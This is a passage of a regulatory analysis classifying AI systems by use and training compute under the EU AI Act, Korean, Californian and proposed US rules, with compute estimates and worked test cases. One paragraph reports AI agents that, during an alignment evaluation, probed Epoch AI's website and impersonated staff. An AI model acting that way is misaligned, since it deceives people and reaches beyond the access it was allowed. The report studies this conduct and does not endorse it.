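The Commission's guidance on classification is late as well. Article 6 required it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

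### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not generally postpone them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

A provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. A provider of software that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect its origin. Providers whose software was already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

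These duties address deception. They do nothing to limit what a system can do once its user knows that it is a machine.

### Intended purpose

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Misuse, even if foreseeable, is by definition outside that purpose. A provider of a high-risk system must plan for misuse, but the possibility of misuse does not normally make a system high-risk.

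This gives providers considerable control over their own classification. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to limit that control by reading all of a provider's materials together. If the terms of service forbid credit scoring but the website advertises the product to lenders with an example of a scored applicant, the prohibition does not change the system's classification. Restrictions must be clear, concrete and consistent across every document.

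The draft is even stricter about systems sold without a specific purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its purpose to include them, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the system will count as high-risk. To keep a general product in the lowest class, a provider therefore has to write real restrictions on its use and market it accordingly.

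It is uncertain whether a court would accept this reading. The Act defines purpose by what the provider specifies, but the Commission infers one from what the provider failed to exclude. The inference is reasonable for a product advertised as suitable for any office task, but harder to defend for a bare programming interface with almost no marketing.

Responsibility can also move to a customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a bank buys a general text-analysis tool and sets it up to score borrowers, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one. Authorities may struggle to find the company that made the change when it consists of a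 few lines of instructions.

### South Korea's high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sorts systems by use. Its upper class, "high-impact AI", covers systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. Article 2 of the Korean Act names ten:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- healthcare services;
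- medical devices;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest;
- assessments that significantly affect individuals' rights, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- transport;
- government decisions about public services;
- student assessment in schools.

The government can add areas by presidential decree.

In the EU, a system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exception applies. In Korea, significant impact is part of the definition of high-impact, so a system in a listed area does not qualify until someone judges its effects to be serious. Operators must review this in advance and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer, which gives those that ask more certainty than the EU's self-assessment does.

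Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

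Article 32 of the Korean Act creates a separate tier based on training compute. The implementing rules set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also require that the system use the most advanced technology and pose broad and serious risks. The operator must assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. The threshold applies to AI systems rather than to models. A system can be in both tiers, in one or in neither.

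### Classes fixed in advance

Critics object that legislators set the EU's risk classes before anyone had examined the systems in them. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which implies a calculation, but that neither its drafters nor the Commission have published a method for calculating it. The classes come from a general judgement about types of use. An exam-scoring tool used by one small college is therefore high-risk, while a companion chatbot with ten million users may face only disclosure requirements.

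*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. Sorting systems more precisely would not answer this objection, because it concerns how heavy the duties are.

The case for fixed classes is that companies can learn their obligations before they build anything, and authorities do not have to prove each product dangerous. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that the product route covers only AI that affects the safety of already regulated products, which spares low-risk products unnecessary burdens. Letting providers calculate their own risk would also encourage what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", choosing methods or measurements to reach a lower class. Article 6(3) already leaves some room for this, because providers judge for themselves whether their systems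 pose a significant risk. The profiling rule is harder to manipulate because it depends on what the software does with personal data, not on an estimate of harm.

Fixed lists work best for harms that legislators already understand, such as unfair credit decisions, and are slow to cover new ones. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. None of the eight covers the design of biological agents or attacks on computer networks, so a system built for either could fall outside the high-risk class unless it also had a listed use or was part of a regulated product. The EU's rules for general-purpose models address some of these dangers by regulating the model instead of its use.

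## How compute-based tiers are assigned

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 both sort models by training compute, so classification starts with an estimate of how many operations training took. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two methods for estimating this, one based on the model's design and one on the chips used to train it.

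### Estimating training compute

For a typical large language model, the design method is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

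Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, needs about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 20 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would give a figure ten times too high and wrongly place the model above the EU's main threshold.

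The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, run at 40% of peak for 35 days, they perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the first example.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with lower-precision numbers, which chips process faster, does not reduce a developer's total.

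Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. One of the annex's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

### The thresholds on one scale

Two American proposals are worth considering alongside the laws already in force: the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is a bill, and a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June and later turned into a draft bill.

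| Training compute above | Source of the rule | Further test | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | Model generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose AI model: documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | None, but the provider can contest the result | Presumed systemic-risk model: notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
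| 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic's framework (proposal) | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Safety framework, risk report every six months, independent evaluation |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a risk framework |
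| 10^26 FLOP | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Most advanced technology, with broad and serious risks | Risk assessment and reduction, incident process |
| 10^26 FLOP | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Transparency and incident reports, then audits, then continuous outside assessment |

New York's RAISE Act also used 10^26 when the legislature passed it in June 2025, along with a requirement that the training computation cost more than $100 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. FLI and Aguirre's proposed cap, at 10^27, is higher than any of these thresholds.

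The EU treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission would not classify a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission chose language output as a criterion because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

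The 10^25 line has more serious consequences. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line, or of learning that one will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins, and some will have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

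### Contesting the tier, and designation below the line

Using more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model creates a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results, forecasts and details of the model's design. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as proof that a model belongs in a lower tier, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk.

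The definition is relative, so the capability needed for the upper tier rises as the best models improve. A provider whose model is barely over 10^25 FLOP has a better argument against being placed in the upper tier now than in 2023. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it judges such arguments.

The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, its training data, its performance on benchmarks and the number of people and businesses that use it. The upper-tier duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after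 six months if it has new reasons.

This power makes the EU's threshold less rigid than California's. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside the frontier tier however dangerous it turns out to be. The EU can correct such a mistake if someone notices the model and officials act before it spreads. For an open-weight model, designation may come too late to matter much, because the provider cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

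### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It was still before Congress in October.

Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or started to, would be a "frontier developer". The higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

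Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each tier must do:

- **All frontier developers** publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers** also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly independent audit.
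- **Very large developers** also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that overlap with it.

A company must meet both financial tests to leave the lowest tier. A research company that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay there, even if it had the most capable model. Anthropic's framework would cover that company if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because it requires only one of the two, revenue or spending, to be high enough.

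Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describes the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. As of late October it was a discussion draft that no member of Congress had introduced, and Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

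Anthropic's draft has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, which makes it look stricter, but it gives the government weaker powers. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators would need no licence and that the department could never set standards for them. A company with a model at 3 × 10^25 might therefore have duties under Anthropic's draft and none under the FRONTIER Act, while the makers of the largest models would face closer supervision under that Act.

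### What counts towards the total

The EU counts compute in two ways. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, only operations that directly update the parameters count. To determine whether a model belongs in that tier, the provider counts nearly all operations that improved the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the provider | Safety tests and other evaluations |
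| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing model whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation |
| | Failed experiments and the training of reward models |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell such data apart from everything else on the internet. This gives developers an odd incentive to post their generated data online, since they can then apparently leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

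The rule on distillation matters more, because Aguirre's wider count includes the large model's training and the Commission's does not. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model with 200 billion active parameters, then used that model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a small model with 8 billion parameters.

- Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
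- Writing the text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The EU total is about 2.2 × 10^24, well below the systemic-risk line.
- Aguirre's total is above 2 × 10^26, so the small model could not use his low-compute safe harbour.

The EU total depends on how much generated text the company discards. If the large model wrote ten versions of every passage and the company kept only the best, writing the text would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that the small model poses systemic risk.

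The FRONTIER Act counts later modifications the same way SB 53 does, and neither has a rule for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for distilling them cost more than $5 million.

Aguirre's count fits the purpose of a compute threshold better, because a distilled model can have much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. But it is harder to apply, because a company that trains on a competitor's model outputs may not know how much compute the competitor used. It is also unclear how much AI-written text a training set could contain before the rule applied, now that so much of the public internet comes from language models.

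### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the compute threshold for that type of model, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

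The rule uses a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a bigger model. A fixed number of operations would cover routine changes to large models and miss thorough retraining of small ones. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model under the bill.

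When a new provider modifies an existing model, its documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the law presumes that the modified version is one too, and the new provider takes on the full upper-tier duties.

To become responsible for the model with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier would have to use more than a third of that compute. This is over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on almost 7 trillion further tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach this level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that fine-tuning and similar methods can make a model more capable with far less compute than its original training used. A modifier could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without becoming responsible for it.

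The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk line. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the line. The first company's training compute was below the line, and the second company is not a provider under the one-third test because it added less than a third of the original compute. That test is only indicative, however, and the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the second company responsible.

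### Compute as a first filter

Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, and regulators can check the estimate afterwards against records of chip use. Other measures of danger lack these practical advantages. No one can run a capability test until the model exists, and a developer may be able to influence the result by choosing how hard to test.

Compute is also connected to what a model can do. A model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, but its practical abilities improve less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early GPT-3 models, which could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But regulators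 often care about an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a model can give working instructions for a weapon. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear in a larger model, regulators have good reason to examine every model above a certain size.

High thresholds also exempt most developers. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. University groups and small companies rarely have that much to spend on a single model.

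The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Supporters of thresholds reply that the largest models will usually show a dangerous ability first, which gives governments time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. That is a fair argument for monitoring the largest models, but the extra time helps only if governments use it, and the argument doesn't address the smaller models that later gain the same ability.

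No threshold in force counts the computation a model uses when it runs, although FLI and Aguirre's proposed limit on running speed would. A model that works through a question at length, or tries many solutions and checks them, can outperform the same model answering immediately. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, further weakens the thresholds where the law does not count the large model's training compute. A general threshold also does not suit every kind of model, so the revoked US executive order set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

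Most supporters accept that compute should only decide which models get a closer look. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends capability evaluations as a complement. Anthropic's framework also allows for a future threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. The weakness of this two-stage approach is that nobody has to evaluate models below the compute threshold. Unless regulators can designate such models individually, as they can in the EU, they have no way to correct a wrong exclusion.

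### Whether 10^25 still marks the frontier

On 17 October 2026, the day after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, the former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he argued that smaller developers would struggle with costs that the leading companies could easily absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

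Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer separates the leading models from the rest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the compute used for leading models would grow from 10^25 to 10^27 in about three years.

His warning about startups is less convincing as an objection to Anthropic's framework, which covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few startups meet either condition. The warning applies better to the EU's threshold, which has no financial test.

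Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to supervise the few companies at the frontier, it should rise as they train larger models. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help cause a catastrophe should fall, because better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. Sacks's comparison with the leading models is relevant mainly to the first aim.

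The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and add benchmarks to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years and account for improvements in algorithms, but they could not lower it.

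## Classifying a frontier chat assistant

The leading models behind chat assistants in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. They serve here as real examples of the first test case, a chat assistant whose model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and which comes either as conversation only or with a browser and the ability to run code. We can't be certain that all three models exceed 10^26 FLOP, because their developers don't publish the parameter and token counts used in the standard formula for estimating training compute.

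### Training compute in 2026

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of training compute. The largest run it lists is for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, gives 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Even if the Grok 4 estimate is a "confident" one, its interval runs from about 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which includes the RT-4 cap.

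When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The method is little help with the current leaders because Epoch AI does not use it for models that reason at length before answering. The extra computation at that stage may change the relationship between training compute and scores.

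LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a recent statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in a reply that the statement covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so Fable could still have used more.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a higher guess from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power.

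| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, graded speculative |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, graded high-precision |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10^26 | Anthropic, quoted by backslashN |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Claude Mythos | 10^27 | Greenblatt's speculation |
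| Anthropic's next model, delayed to January 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess |

The evidence on the other two companies is thinner. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 and, before GPT-6 existed, forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more. Epoch AI gave no number for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged that the model had probably passed 10^25 in 2025. Gemini 4 is two generations newer in name and much more capable.

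### Which thresholds the models pass

All three models are almost certainly above the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was already at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and a Claude model's training compute would have to be less than a tenth of Anthropic's stated ceiling to fall below the threshold.

It is much harder to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. The test case is specified to be above it, and Fable 5.2 probably is too. But many of Anthropic's 2026 models are apparently below it, including some that Anthropic describes as pushing the frontier of capabilities. Those are not frontier models under SB 53, so Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports for them. Epoch AI had projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If other companies now use as little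 training compute as Anthropic, the law will cover fewer leading models than that projection suggests.

No released model is known to have passed 10^27 FLOP. Mythos may have, if Greenblatt is right, but his round figure is exactly at the threshold and has no stated margin of error. The leading companies could manage such a run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that it would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. If these were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take almost five months and cost about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A model in RT-4 may therefore be on sale already or only months away.

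A model's compute total also depends on the counting method. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos 5. The EU would exclude Mythos's training compute from Opus's total, while Aguirre would include it. Under Aguirre's method, a model could be under Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling and still be close to the RT-4 cap.

RT-4 also limits running systems to 10^20 FLOP/s, but Aguirre's accounting rules lead to different results for a chat assistant. He defines the rate as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time since the last one. One customer's conversation doesn't affect another's, so under this definition each counts separately and ordinary chats fall far below the limit. But he also suggests using the cluster's total speed as an approximation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle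 has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s on Aguirre's conversion. If total speed counted, running an assistant on more than a seventh of that site would be illegal.

The definition is the better guide, because Aguirre wants the cap to stop an AI from operating too quickly, and serving more customers does not make any one conversation faster. Under that definition, the cap would still apply to a very large team of agents working on one shared answer, since each agent's work could affect the result.

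### Light duties for the product, heavy ones for the model

A general assistant ranks near the bottom of the risk scale under the EU's use-based rules. It has no banned purpose, it is not part of a regulated product, and answering questions is not a listed high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it keeps this classification only if the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses such as hiring.

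If the exclusions hold, mainly the transparency duties remain, which are to disclose that the assistant is a machine and to mark its output. More than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on this by the time the rules took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Adding a browser and the ability to run code does not give the assistant a new purpose, so both configurations have the same duties.

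The model inside the assistant was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so EU law presumes that it is a systemic-risk model, and its provider must meet all the upper-tier duties. The EU's strictest requirements for this product therefore come from the compute rule, and a company that checked only the list of uses would miss them.

The provider of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would have almost no chance of successfully contesting that presumption, because it would have to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission also advises providers that contest the presumption to describe the model's expected tool use, so tools can affect the Commission's view of a model's capabilities even though they add nothing to its training compute.

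A provider's notification under the EU rules must give the training compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, so the European Commission should already have the numbers that outsiders are estimating. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, the EU would regard the two as one model and add the compute from the later training to its total.

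### The conversation-only version under FLI's test

In its examples for the autonomy-graded tiers, FLI puts GPT-4 in RT-1 because it has strong generality but neither of the other two properties. It puts OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because o3 added expert-level performance.

Today's assistants are at least as general as o3. As evidence of o3's competence, FLI cited its score of 85% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. So if o3 has strong intelligence, its successors do too.

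A company that wanted a lower tier could cite Epoch AI's November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If strong intelligence meant doing an expert's whole job, the assistant would have only one strong property and would drop to RT-1, which does not require registration before training. That reading is hard to reconcile with FLI's treatment of o3, which would presumably have failed the same test.

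The conversation-only version does not meet FLI's remaining criterion, autonomy, because it produces text and then stops until the user replies. It is therefore in RT-2.

FLI seems to have classified o3 without its tools. The same document mentions OpenAI's Deep research, which ran on a version of o3 and browsed the web in many steps to produce a report. If FLI had classified that product instead of the model, it would have been hard to argue that the product lacked strong autonomy.

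### What tools change

With a browser and a way to run code, the assistant can carry out long tasks and act on systems outside the chat. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the most advanced model at computer use, browsing, cybersecurity and other tasks, and reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

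Abilities like these are enough to meet FLI's autonomy test. The tool-using version therefore has all three strong properties and belongs in RT-3.

Tools also give a model new ways to misbehave. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed its website and impersonated staff. This happened during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether AI behaves as people intend) involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

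An assistant without tools could not have sent any requests to the site. So if a company gets approval for the conversation-only version and later adds tools, the evidence behind the approval may reveal little about how the new version will behave.

### From RT-2 to RT-3 without a new feature

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes any system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without significant oversight. Applied to the conversation-only version, it works like this:

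1. As sold, the assistant only talks, so it does not qualify on its present behaviour.
2. The tool-using version has the same trained parameters. The difference is ordinary software, which the company has already written.
3. With that software, the assistant can do many-step tasks by itself, so the company can easily make the conversation-only version do them.
4. The conversation-only version therefore has strong autonomy as well as generality and intelligence, and it moves from RT-2 to RT-3.

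The company could object at step 3 that outsiders cannot add the tools, because the parameters are secret and customers get only a chat window. The objection is fair for ordinary users, and Aguirre does not specify who has to find the change easy. But a chat window takes in and returns text, which is nearly all an agent needs. A programmer could write a script that runs the commands in each reply and pastes the results into the next message. The company could detect and block such accounts, but it would then be relying on its own policing to stay in the lower tier.

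Aguirre's wording also closes a gap in FLI's. Under FLI's wording, a company could register a conversation-only assistant, train the model, and later decide to add a browser. It would need RT-3 certification to sell the new version, but it would already have trained the model without approval of the safety and security plan that RT-3 requires before training. Aguirre would put both versions of the assistant in RT-3 from the start.

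The drawback of Aguirre's version is that the company gains nothing by removing the tools. It faces the same requirements with or without the browser, whereas under FLI's version, leaving the browser out exempts it from providing a formal proof that no one can yet produce for a large neural network.

Aguirre's RT-4 might cover only models that already qualify for RT-3, which would exempt a passive model above the compute cap. A frontier assistant would not be exempt, because he does not count it as passive. Both configurations would therefore be illegal above 10^27 FLOP under either reading of RT-4.

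The test-case assistant's makers would be strictly liable unless they could prove it safe, because it is neither weak, narrow nor passive and its training compute is too high for Aguirre's low-compute safe harbour. The Claude models below 10^26 might qualify for that safe harbour and avoid strict liability, even if they were in RT-3. Legislators would have to set the limit as high as Aguirre allows, and the models' training compute would have to stay under it after adding that of any model used for distillation.

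### The deciding facts

| Rule | Result | Deciding fact | Main duty | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, by use | Transparency tier, both configurations | Sold for general purposes, with high-risk uses excluded | Disclose the machine, mark its output | A customer sets it up to screen job applicants |
| EU, by compute | Systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure it | Less than 10^25 FLOP and no designation by the Commission |
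| California, by compute | Frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large developers | A training total of 10^26 FLOP or less |
| FLI, conversation only | RT-2 | Only answers questions | Registration, then an approved risk assessment | Adding a browser and code execution moves it to RT-3 |
| FLI, with tools | RT-3 | Can complete many-step tasks alone | Approved plan before training, then formal verification | Requiring a person to approve each step could return it to RT-2 |
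| Aguirre, both configurations | RT-3 | Tools are easy to add | Approved plan before training, then a safety case | Retraining the model so that it plans poorly even with tools |

Some of these changes are much smaller than others. A company can switch on a browser in an afternoon, and a customer can turn a general assistant into a hiring tool with a few lines of instructions. Getting a frontier model under the EU's compute threshold would mean training a different model. California's threshold is the one a real product could cross almost by accident. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model after another 6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, even if its purpose and tools stayed the same.

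## Classifying a coding agent built on a mid-sized open model

In the second test case, one company developed the open-weight base model, and a second, small firm fine-tuned it for programming and built the agent around it. Anyone classifying the agent must first decide whether to assess the base model, the fine-tuned model or the finished product.

### Training compute

With 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the standard formula gives the base model's training compute:

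6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

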